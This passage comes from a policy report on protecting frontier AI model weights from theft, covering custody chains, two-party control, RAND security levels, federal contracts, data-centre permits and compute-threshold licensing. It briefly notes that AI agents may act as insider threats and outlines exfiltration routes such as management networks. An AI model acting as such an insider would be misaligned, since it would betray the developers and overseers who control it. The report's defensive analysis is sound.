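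A standard that protected only the final weights would also leave checkpoints unprotected. These are copies of a partly trained model that a developer saves so that training can resume after a fault. A checkpoint from near the end of training is probably worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. FAI wanted developers to treat the places that store checkpoints as highly privileged systems.

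### What a chain of custody proves

In July 2023 Anthropic recommended the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) together with Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a scheme for showing where software came from. Anthropic argued that the two would give every deployed model a chain of custody back to the company that made it.

For a model, the chain might start when training ends, with the developer's system calculating a hash of the weights file that would change if anyone altered the file. The system would then write a record of the hash, the training code and data, and the machines used, and sign it with a cryptographic key that no employee can use directly. Before loading the model, a server would recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone had altered or replaced the file, the check would fail and the model wouldn't run.

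Recording a hash of a model's weights protects their integrity much better than their secrecy. A thief can copy the weights without altering the record and run the copy on servers that never check hashes. Retraining the copy changes its hash, so the record would not reliably identify stolen weights either.

The same checks protect against theft mostly indirectly, by making it harder to slip malicious code into the software that handles the weights. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022 attackers planted a malicious component called torchtriton among the packages that PyTorch, a popular tool for training models, relies on. RAND asked for the third SLSA level at SL4, but called it "far from a guarantee". A program can meet the SLSA requirements while depending on other software that doesn't, so a good rating for PyTorch alone would not have ruled out torchtriton. A rating also doesn't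 show that the supplier is honest.

Anthropic described producing a model as almost identical to building software. However, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result, while hardly anyone would repeat a training run that costs many millions of dollars just to check a record. Someone verifying a model therefore has to put more trust in the developer's own account.

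### One engineer's request under two-party control

Anthropic also called for two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to the critical systems. A person who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and gets access for a limited time.

Suppose an engineer has to repair a storage server that holds weights. She can't log in to it by default, so she files a request that names the server, describes the fault and asks for two hours. A colleague who knows about the fault approves the request. The system then gives her a credential that works only on that server, records what she does with it, and cancels it after two hours. An outsider who steals her password that night still can't reach the weights, because no colleague has approved a new request. If a foreign intelligence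 service has recruited her, she needs a believable reason for each request and leaves a record under her name.

At SL3, RAND wanted several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights, and it wanted the number of copies set in advance. It also insisted that nobody be able to bypass approval of security-critical code, for instance by forcing a change through with a command or editing the files directly.

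Two-party control can fail because busy colleagues may approve whatever they see, and two disloyal employees can approve each other's requests. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of the 50 engineers who may approve requests. If engineers choose their own approvers, the control does not stop that pair. If the system picks an approver at random, it will pick the accomplice only once in 49 times on average, and an honest colleague will see the request the rest of the time. A standard that required "two-party control" without saying who chooses the second party would miss most of this benefit.

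*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) fills in some of these details. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart helps to lead. The draft builds on an existing NIST control on dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action and whose notes suggest rotating that duty to make collusion harder. It adds that at least one of the two must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. It also calls for cryptography to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone.

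### Official guidance on AI, 2023–2024

In November 2023, Britain and the United States, with partners including Australia, published the first government guidelines written specifically for securing AI systems. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, and draw on the SSDF among other sources (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). The deployment part covers protecting models from compromise and loss. *UK US Cybersecurity Agencies Release New Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, by the law firm Reed Smith, lists "Protect your model continuously" among the headings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had aimed the guidelines mainly at providers of AI systems that use models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external interface. Some of these providers don't hold the weights themselves and only send requests to somebody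 else's model. The guidelines set out principles for good engineering and do not define graded levels of protection.

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published with American and foreign partners in April 2024, was much more concrete about weights. It told organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses them on request. It recommended login methods that resist phishing. For the storage hardware, it suggested disabling communications that the system doesn't need and guarding against signals that leak from the equipment. It also told organisations to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for instance in a vault or a separate restricted zone.

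Several of these measures also appear in RAND's fourth and fifth security levels, published a month later. But the NSA was writing for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who deploy AI built by others, and it asked for the hardware protections only "as feasible". Frontier developers could adopt the whole list but were not required to.

NIST added two documents in July 2024: a version of the SSDF for AI development, and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, which also addressed theft. Neither bound private developers. They may matter most to a future standard as material to build on, since NIST names both among the sources for a later, more detailed project on AI security controls.

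### The 2025 proposal for a data centre standard

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in 2025 that the standard should cover the whole data centre. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It pointed out that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and that companies were building them very fast. A standard that arrives after the building boom will cost more to follow, because shielding and separate networks are cheaper to include in the plans than to add later.

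IAPS wanted the standard to come in phases. The first would codify current best practice, and later phases would add protections strong enough to resist attacks by sophisticated states. NIST's Computer Security Division would write it with CAISI, the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the NSA's AI Security Center and industry. Companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they were, and government could refer to it in contracts and export rules.

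The other three recommendations support the first. Government should fund research into neglected defences, for example by adding two programme managers at DARPA, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. Companies should share incidents and near misses with government. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Government should also identify which important data centre components come from China and move their production somewhere more trusted. A standard would eventually need all of this, because nobody can require a defence that doesn't exist or update a rule without knowing which attacks have succeeded.

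IAPS also described how a thief could send weights out through the main network, hidden channels, or the management network that administrators use to control the machines. The management network is easy to overlook. Each server has a small separate computer on its main circuit board that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely, even if its operating system has failed. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who controls this device may be able to take over the server itself. FAI recommended giving management networks the same priority as an organisation's most critical systems. Since three separate studies identify this weakness, a federal standard should probably cover it from the start.

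### NIST's drafts since late 2025

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) applied the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It recommends that organisations keep inventories of their models, keys and data, as Farmer and Abutouq note in *Cyber AI Profiles*. This is useful for protecting weights because a company can't guard copies it doesn't know about. But the profile gives no specific instructions for reaching the results it recommends, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The Cybersecurity Framework has the same limitation.

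The second kind is the control overlay, which adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. Many controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, leave details for each organisation to define. One requires security vestibules, small chambers with two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. In the SL5 Task Force's draft overlay, Thiergart and colleagues specified every entrance and exit of the area that holds protected systems, which an inspector can check.

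How strict the standard would be depends largely on which set of controls the overlay starts from. NIST classifies systems as low, moderate or high impact according to how much harm a breach would do, and assigns more controls to the higher categories. In a January outline, NIST (2026) assumes a moderate-impact system, whereas FAI recommended starting from the high-impact set for frontier training. The outline covers predictive AI, such as forecasting tools, so it doesn't show how much protection NIST thinks frontier weights need. If NIST made the same assumption for frontier weights, the standard would fall well below RAND's fourth level. NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and the project description lists model weights among the components to cover.

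The draft of July 2026 comes closest to what IAPS had asked for. NIST's information technology laboratory and CAISI produced it in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for high-security data centre standards. Guo and Tomlinson list model theft as a major threat and treat both employees and AI agents as possible insider threats. They recommend continuous checks on every user and device, detailed logs, confidential computing and human approval of critical actions. They acknowledge that standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data centres are lacking.

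Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, personnel and supplier management to other work. Those areas include several of the attack routes on which RAND's experts disagreed most. Lawyers at the firm Wiley predicted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the draft would help shape what government expects of AI data centres. They noted that its measures apply more to data centre operators than to their tenants or the owners of the models. If a developer rents its computers, the data centre operator would therefore do much of the work.

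### Could RAND's levels serve as the standard?

RAND's security levels have an advantage over the general frameworks because each level is defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. An official could write "SL4" into a rule, and people in the industry would roughly understand it. But RAND did not write its lists of security measures as a standard, and it borrowed much of their detail from existing standards.

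| RAND level | Standards RAND cites | Their original purpose | Examples of what RAND adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | SSDF | Writing and maintaining software securely | Weights kept only on servers, with a watch for stray copies |
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
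| SL4 | FedRAMP High and SLSA Level 3 | Cloud services for federal agencies; tracing how software was built | Hardware limits on output, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | The most sensitive classified intelligence | Complete isolation, or a sealed device that cannot release the weights |

FedRAMP is the federal programme that approves cloud services for use by agencies. FedRAMP High already provides much more assurance than the Cybersecurity Framework, which largely lets a company decide how much protection is enough. Government chooses the controls, an assessor checks them, and the company has to keep showing that they work. But FedRAMP mainly protects an agency's data inside a cloud service. It was not written for researchers who need to run experimental code on highly valuable model weights, which is why RAND added so much at that level.

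Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only if they are approved for that subject. The rules for rooms that hold it show how far SL5 is from ordinary practice. As Thiergart and colleagues summarise them, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Shielding must stop radio signals from escaping, and every device must connect by cable. If secret material is left out in the room, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. The Cybersecurity Framework is compatible with such a room but includes none of these requirements.

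RAND adopted the substance of these regimes but did not require FedRAMP certification at SL4 or government accreditation at SL5. That was sensible in advice to companies, but a federal standard has to specify who decides whether a developer meets it.

In the SL5 Task Force's draft, an adaptation by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, a company clearance replaces the government one, and the company designates which models need protection. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore lower its costs by designating fewer models. These choices suit the draft's purpose, which is to help willing companies prepare for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If government made the draft binding, it would have to take at least some of these decisions away from the company.

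RAND's text would also need editing before an auditor could use it. For example, it specifies that the sealed device's casing meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption hardware, which has only four levels.

### Prescribed controls or tested outcomes

A standard can list what developers must install or specify what an attacker must not be able to do. RAND saw risks in both approaches. A developer might follow a flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure, while a detailed list might distract it from weaknesses specific to its own systems. Lists also go out of date quickly because the industry redesigns its computers every year or two.

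Testing outcomes avoids some of this, but passing a test is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Suppose a class of attacker would succeed in one attempt out of ten. A developer would then pass a single realistic test 90 per cent of the time, and five in a row 59 per cent of the time. RAND's rule of testing each layer of defence separately makes each test more informative, because the failure of any one layer counts as a failure of the whole system. But some methods of attack, such as threats against staff, can't be tested realistically.

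A limit on outgoing data combines the two approaches because it is a prescribed control that an inspector can measure. It caps how fast a thief can take the weights over the network, whatever method they use. Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit around every enclosure that holds protected weights, so that the limit works even if other defences fail. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits only as an optional addition for certain high-security data centres.

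Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that the limit might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because anything larger would have to travel between sites on encrypted drives. Yet companies are moving towards this kind of training because a single site can run short of power. The researchers have asked for evidence on whether any long-distance connection could be made safe enough, and say they may change the requirement in response. If government had already put the rule into law, changing it would take much longer.

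A standard could prescribe the measures for SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed on them, and have auditors check them. The experts did not largely agree on the measures for SL4, so a list alone would give false confidence, and a developer should also have to withstand attacks by capable testers. Hardly anyone outside a few intelligence agencies could stage a realistic test at SL5, so a standard would have to rely heavily on prescribed isolation and on the judgement of officials who know what those agencies can do.

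## Could government get better security through contracts and permits?

A voluntary standard does little until companies have a reason to follow it. Congress could give them one by passing a law, but in 2023 several researchers proposed a quicker way: making security a condition of things developers want from government, starting with federal contracts. By late 2024 the Institute for Progress was also considering tying security to land, electricity and building permits.

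### A condition of selling to government

In April 2023, Jason Matheny asked for security terms in the Defense Department's contracts. On 20 July, Fist and colleagues at CNAS proposed extending the idea to the whole government. They recommended that the White House science office set minimum standards for frontier developers that receive government contracts, and called this a "potential middle ground between voluntary and mandatory standards". They expected most leading developers to comply because federal contracts are a powerful incentive, but they gave no figures for how much federal business developers had or wanted.

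They also wanted every agency to apply the same rules, for example through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing. Without common rules, a developer could sell to whichever agency required the least. Besides cybersecurity, they wanted contracts to require other practices, including assessing a model's risks before training and release, and having an internal audit team with some independence from management. They also asked Congress to license frontier models, so they did not expect contracts alone to be enough.

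Unlike an ordinary purchasing rule, a contract meant to prevent the theft of model weights would have to cover every copy, including those that no agency uses. An agency that buys access to a model worries mainly about its own data, which it can protect by having the developer run the model on a separate, secure system. But the developer would still keep copies of the same weights on its research servers, and a thief could take them from there instead.

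### What happened to the 2021 software rule

Anthropic cited Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2021), as a precedent for using contracts this way. Under that order, officials wrote guidance on developing software securely, and the White House budget office had to make agencies buy only from companies that attested to following it. An attestation is the seller's own signed statement, so no one has to inspect anything before the sale. The standard process did not take effect across government until 2024, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

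The evidence that this improved security is thin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had met 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements, according to SC Media's *GAO: Most Biden cybersecurity EO requirements achieved*. But GAO was checking whether agencies had followed the order, not whether suppliers' software had become harder to attack. Testing that would require comparing products sold to government with similar products that were not, before and after the rule.

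In *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity*, an order of 16 January, President Biden (2025) said that some suppliers commit to good practice "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". He planned to have suppliers send supporting evidence to CISA, which would check a sample of the attestations. The national cyber director would publish the results, naming each company, and could refer failures to the attorney general.

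After the change of president, the White House (2025) struck the checks from Biden's order in June 2025. On 23 January 2026, the budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the attestation rule. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. Morrison Foerster expected this to create more uncertainty for companies that sell software to government. Leaving the decision to each agency is also close to the opposite of the uniform rules that Fist and colleagues had wanted.

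"Unproven" is a fair description. But the rule relied on companies' own assurances, and government dropped its plan to check them before anyone could see whether checking helped. The episode is good evidence against relying on signed promises to protect model weights, but much weaker evidence against contracts that allow inspections.

### Reaching developers through cloud companies

On 25 July 2023, five days after the CNAS response, Anthropic recommended that governments require two-party control and secure development practices from the AI companies and cloud providers they contract with. Fist and colleagues had also included cloud companies. Anthropic expected the requirements on cloud providers to have "an effect similar to broad market regulation" and to work before any regulation was ready.

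The reasoning is that a developer may sell nothing to government but rent its computers from a cloud company that does. If that company has to secure all its AI data centres to keep its federal customers, the developer's weights will be kept in a safer building on safer machines, whether or not the developer asked for this. Government would need to deal with only a few large suppliers, which would probably find the federal market harder to give up than developers would.

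A cloud company could avoid much of this by building separate facilities for government. Amazon, for example, runs an isolated cloud for the CIA. In October 2024 the Institute for Progress thought it highly unlikely that such a system could also handle large-scale AI training. A contract that covered only the government's own cloud would not cover the data centres where developers train their models, so the condition would have to apply wherever the company hosts frontier weights.

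Even then, a cloud company can guard its servers but can't easily stop a customer from letting hundreds of the customer's employees copy the weights. Conditions on cloud companies also don't cover developers that build their own data centres. But those developers need a lot of electricity, and government can help them get it.

### Security in exchange for power

The Institute for Progress developed this exchange in a series of papers on building AI data centres in the United States, but the security conditions were not specific until 2025.

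| Date | What government would offer | What it would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No specific offer | No conditions, though better security technology was one of the series' three goals |
| October 2024 | Faster permits and shared financing for power plants in "special compute zones" | "Minimum security requirements", without details |
| Early 2025 | The same, plus loans under the Defense Production Act | Seven named standards and schemes, including FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Level 3 certification for contractors |
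| 2025, in advice on the AI Action Plan | Much the same | Four of those seven |

The overview, Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), only asked whether companies had enough reason to develop secure technology. The October paper proposed that the next generation of training clusters aim for SL4, RAND's fourth security level, but it mentioned conditions in only one sentence, which said that government "could" attach them. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress published the fuller plan that the paper had promised for the next administration. Under that plan, government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times larger than the biggest then running. In return, the companies that built, ran and used the clusters would have to invest enough in security to resist the most sophisticated attackers.

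Judging by the plan's own figures, developers might accept because they care much more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply. Building a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while the electricity to run each chip cost only about $550 a year. The October paper projected that the largest clusters of 2030 would have about a million chips. At the H100 price, leaving that many idle for one month would waste more than $900 million. A developer could avoid some of this loss by buying its chips later, but it would still fall behind its rivals. Datta, in a talk also called *Compute in America*, said the main obstacle was permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits, not a shortage of energy. He cited a transmission line that took a decade to approve.

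The exchange was also meant to ease the competition that discourages spending on security. If extra security brings power a year sooner, a developer that invests in it may gain ground on its rivals instead of losing it. The Institute for Progress pointed out that government already attaches security conditions to some subsidies. Chipmakers funded under the CHIPS and Science Act, for instance, must show how they will protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the terms. Such conditions are therefore legally and politically possible, but the paper did not show that they had prevented any thefts.

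The Institute for Progress acknowledged in its plan that the seven standards would not be enough against the strongest attackers. It therefore also called for federal agencies to help by screening staff, tracking equipment on its way to the site and testing the defences. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, the institute proposed the same exchange with a shorter list of standards, and again called for direct federal help.

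### A lease that covered model weights

President Biden had already tried a version of this exchange in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (14 January 2025). He told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for frontier AI data centres. Applicants had to submit a security plan, including rules on who could enter and what they could bring in. Security was one of 16 criteria for choosing the winners.

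The lease would require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards would have to protect anything the company kept at the site, or created or handled through its work there, and the order specifically named model weights. The wording seems to cover a model trained there even after the company copies it elsewhere to serve customers. The company would also have to disclose its investors, exclude any that officials considered a security risk, and agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing models for national security risks.

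But the lease terms relied on a standard that nobody had written yet. The order directed NIST to identify "available standards and guidelines" and to develop better ones for frontier AI. The Institute for Progress judged the security requirements insufficient, and also criticised the order for doing too little to speed up permits and for requiring clean energy.

The other terms of the lease were also demanding. Companies would have to pay market value for the land and pay for their own environmental reviews. They would also have to match the data centre's electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power, and plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups. A company willing to improve its security might still have turned down the lease because of these terms.

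President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for choosing the winning companies. In explaining the revocation, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticised "pages of DEI and climate requirements" but not the security terms, which the revocation also removed. The replacement order, Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers large AI data centres federal land, faster reviews and financial support such as loans and grants. It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a full environmental review. It refers to national security in general terms but does not mention protecting model weights.

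Developers can therefore seek much of the help the Institute for Progress wanted to offer them without promising better security in return. Officials could still write security terms into individual leases and loans, but the order doesn't tell them to. Giving help without such terms leaves government with less to offer in exchange for better security.

### What if a developer declines?

Contracts give government little leverage over a developer that earns little from federal customers. Suppose agencies pay a developer $300 million a year, of which $100 million is profit. The developer would accept a security condition that costs $40 million a year, which might pay for good ordinary security. It would refuse one that costs $400 million a year, as a fully isolated research network might, because it would lose less by giving up the federal business. These numbers are hypothetical, but a contract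 of that size would be small compared with private investment in AI. In January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced plans to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. A $300 million contract is about a quarter of one per cent of that yearly amount.

Developers can also decline federal land. In a report on AI infrastructure, Anthropic wanted them to have the option of building on federal land "alongside private lands". xAI powered its Tennessee data centre with about 14 on-site gas turbines, according to the October 2024 paper. If the conditions were too demanding, a company might also build abroad, where the Institute for Progress thought its models would be easier to steal. Developers with the weakest security would probably be the most likely to refuse, since they would have to spend the most to comply. A voluntary exchange could therefore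 improve security at the better-protected companies without reaching the ones that worry officials most.

Government can gain bargaining power by offering developers something more valuable than a contract, as the Institute for Progress proposed, or by putting conditions on the cloud companies they depend on. It can also demand more security when it offers more. An ordinary contract might reasonably require the basic protections of RAND's second security level (SL2), while only a company that receives years of faster permits and federal financing would have to meet the fourth (SL4).

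Under President Trump's June 2026 order, officials may ask developers for up to 30 days' early access to their most capable new models, partly so that they can use the models to secure critical infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These voluntary agreements include cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but they seem intended mainly to protect a developer's model while officials are using it. An agency that needs a model for its own defence can't easily threaten to stop using it over the developer's poor security.

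### Making a condition last

The history of the software rule suggests that conditions turn into paperwork when nobody checks them. A lease or a loan gives officials more chances to check than a one-off purchase, because they deal with the company for years. For example, they could pay out a loan in stages and release each payment only if the company's defences withstand a realistic test attack. This would cost government more than collecting forms, and it would need the same scarce testers as other parts of a security programme.

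Conditions that depend on a president's order are also easy to undo. Biden's lease terms lasted six months, and his plan to check attestations lasted about five. A developer needs years to build isolated networks and train a large security team. If it expects the next administration to drop a requirement, it has good reason to do the minimum and wait. A signed lease or loan would be harder to undo, because it binds both sides whoever is president. Congress could also write the conditions into the law that provides the money, as it did with some of the limits on chip subsidies.

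## When should security become compulsory?

Only a law can bind a developer that turns down government contracts, leases and loans. In 2023 and 2024 several researchers outlined such a law. Anyone drafting one has to decide what makes a developer subject to it (the trigger), what the developer must then do, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for breaking it. The researchers wrote far more about the trigger than about the penalty.

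Most proposals used a compute threshold, under which a rule applies once training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The main alternative is a capability threshold, under which the rule applies once someone has shown that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

### From reporting to licensing

Jason Matheny's proposal, made to the House science committee on 22 June 2023, was the mildest. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked government to require companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. Reporting alone would not prevent theft, so he still relied on terms in federal contracts for that. He also suggested research into controls built into AI chips that would stop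 anyone from developing a large model without safeguards.

Matheny went further in remarks quoted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), saying that the country needed a licensing regime, with "certain guarantees of security" before companies deployed the largest and most capable models.

Jeff Alstott proposed a direct duty to prevent theft in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), the September 2023 testimony that also suggested a safe harbour. Anyone using more than 10²⁶ operations to make a model would have to maintain "responsible security procedures" during and after training. The duty would cover the people who handle the hardware as well as those who handle the code. Under a separate rule he proposed, operators of clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips would have to report the clusters, secure them adequately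 and check the identity of any customer running a very large computation.

Alstott also wanted independent assessors to examine these models before training, periodically during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Government could hold back a model until its developer had fixed any safety or security problems. At the same hearing, Senator Mitt Romney asked whether the country should license the most advanced models and, if so, "who should be doing the licensing" (Romney (2023), in *Opening Statement*). Alstott didn't name an agency or a penalty in his written testimony.

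*Frontier AI Regulation* and the CNAS response to the White House science office had already proposed licences in July 2023. The first had 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models would need the licences. Tim Fist worked on both documents, so they are not independent endorsements.

A government can require a licence to release a model or to develop one. Only a development licence does much to prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen before release. Anderljung and colleagues noted this and suggested a development licence could require enough security to protect models from theft. They compared it to the federal programme for dangerous pathogens, under which laboratories register with government, follow handling rules, screen staff and submit to inspections. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk work and might be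 excessive for the models of 2023.

Fist and colleagues wanted government to license deployment and "ideally" development, partly because models can leak or be stolen once they exist. But their example licence conditions were risk assessments and outside evaluations. They discussed cybersecurity separately, as good practice for developers and as a minimum requirement for data centres. A regulator that applied only their example conditions could have licensed a developer without checking how it protected its weights.

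The most far-reaching plan was *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), dated 26 February 2024, from Gladstone AI, a small AI safety company. The State Department commissioned the plan, and work began in October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The department did not endorse it. Harris, Harris and Beall warned that inadequate security could let adversaries steal American models and turn them into weapons. They wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards within one to three years. Congress would then create a regulator with licensing powers and make developers liable under civil and criminal law.

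| Proposal | Trigger | Security duty | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | 1,000 chips, 10²⁶ operations or 100 billion parameters | Report to government; protect models from theft only if a federal contract requires it | Not named | Not named |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Potentially dangerous capabilities, with 10²⁶ operations as one possible test | Protect models from theft, as a possible condition of a development licence | A supervisory authority, not named | Public naming, fines, loss of licence or exclusion from the market |
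| Fist and colleagues, July 2023 | About 10²⁷ bit operations | Get a licence; separately, data centres meet minimum cybersecurity standards | A new federal regulator | Not specified |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10,000 advanced chips for clusters; 10²⁶ operations for models | Secure the cluster; prevent theft and leaks of the model | Not named | Not named |
| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | Set by the regulator; the example is 18 months to match GPT-4 | Follow safety and security safeguards | A task force, then a new licensing agency | Civil and criminal liability |

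None of the five said how strong a developer's defences had to be. RAND did not publish its final security levels until May 2024, so in 2023 the authors had no agreed scale to cite.

### What 10²⁶ operations means

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Alstott's rule would not cover this model unless the developer trained it on at least about 42 trillion tokens. Matheny's reporting rule would cover it even at 16 trillion, because it has more than 100 billion parameters.

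If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Alstott's two thresholds are therefore fairly consistent, since a cluster at his limit could just train a covered model within a year. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days. At Matheny's limit of 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years, but his rule would have required only a report, so covering many clusters would have imposed little burden. Chips also get faster, so the clusters covered by a fixed limit on chip numbers become more powerful each year.

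CNAS's threshold of 10²⁷ and Alstott's of 10²⁶ are in different units. Fist and colleagues, writing for CNAS, counted bit operations, as American export controls do, multiplying each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The CNAS threshold is therefore lower than Alstott's at 16 bits, where it equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, but higher at 8 bits, where it equals 1.25 × 10²⁶. A developer could escape such a rule by switching to shorter numbers, without doing fewer operations. Matheny used the bit measure in April and ordinary operations in June, so his June figure is nominally ten times lower than his April one but about 60 per cent higher at 16 bits.

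The researchers wanted a threshold that only a few rich companies would reach. A 290-day run on 10,000 chips uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Anderljung and colleagues put the computing cost of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million or more, and Fist and colleagues gave a similar figure for their threshold.

Harris and colleagues instead considered the breakout timeline, their term for how long an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their example regime would keep it at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate, roughly 1,000 of the chips assumed above could match it in that time. Keeping the timeline at 18 months might therefore mean controlling clusters a tenth the size of those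 in Alstott's rule. The measure also assumes that nobody steals the weights, because someone who has a copy doesn't need to train anything.

### Why count operations if the danger lies in what a model can do?

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. This definition was difficult to use in a rule about training, because such a rule has to apply before the model exists, and nobody could reliably predict from a training plan what the finished model would be able to do.

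A developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use, because it must budget for them. The number is simple and objective, it has tended to rise with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and a company that can pay for that much computing can also pay for compliance. Fist and colleagues added that officials can use a compute threshold to identify which data centres could produce a covered model. Both groups regarded the number as a stand-in and wanted regulators to assess individual models as well.

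Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation and found none of their options fully satisfying. One was to exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so that universities and small companies would know they were not regulated. This threshold could be less precise, because crossing it would only mean that a model needed a closer look. Another option was to regulate any model that was likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. That threshold would adjust automatically as evidence came in, but a new algorithm or better data could make a model more dangerous than the comparison suggested.

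In summer 2023, CSET and CNAS held workshops on how to define the models that rules should cover, with Microsoft and OpenAI staff as technical contributors. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warned that designing such rules would take deep legal and technical expertise, and that powerful companies might capture the regulator.

### Better algorithms

The same number of operations can train a more capable model each year. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved every eight months. If that trend continues, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in September 2023 would take only about 4.5 × 10²⁴ three years later, far below every threshold in the table.

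In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, announced on 13 March 2024, CNAS research director Paul Scharre projected that by 2030 developers would train frontier models with a million times more effective computing power if trends continued (CNAS, 2024). Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. That is a rise of about tenfold a year. Scharre argued that rules should anticipate much more powerful systems. His report was a forecast rather than a licensing scheme, so it has no trigger, enforcer or penalty to compare with the others.

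Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that equally capable models stay covered. Fist and colleagues also recognised that algorithms would improve, but suggested that the licensing threshold might slowly rise as society got better at managing the risks, to spare smaller companies.

If the aim is to prevent theft, a rising threshold for compulsory security is easier to justify, because models well behind the frontier often have free equivalents and few thieves would bother to steal them. The threshold has to fall if the aim is to control every model that could help someone make a weapon, no matter how many more developers the rules would then cover.

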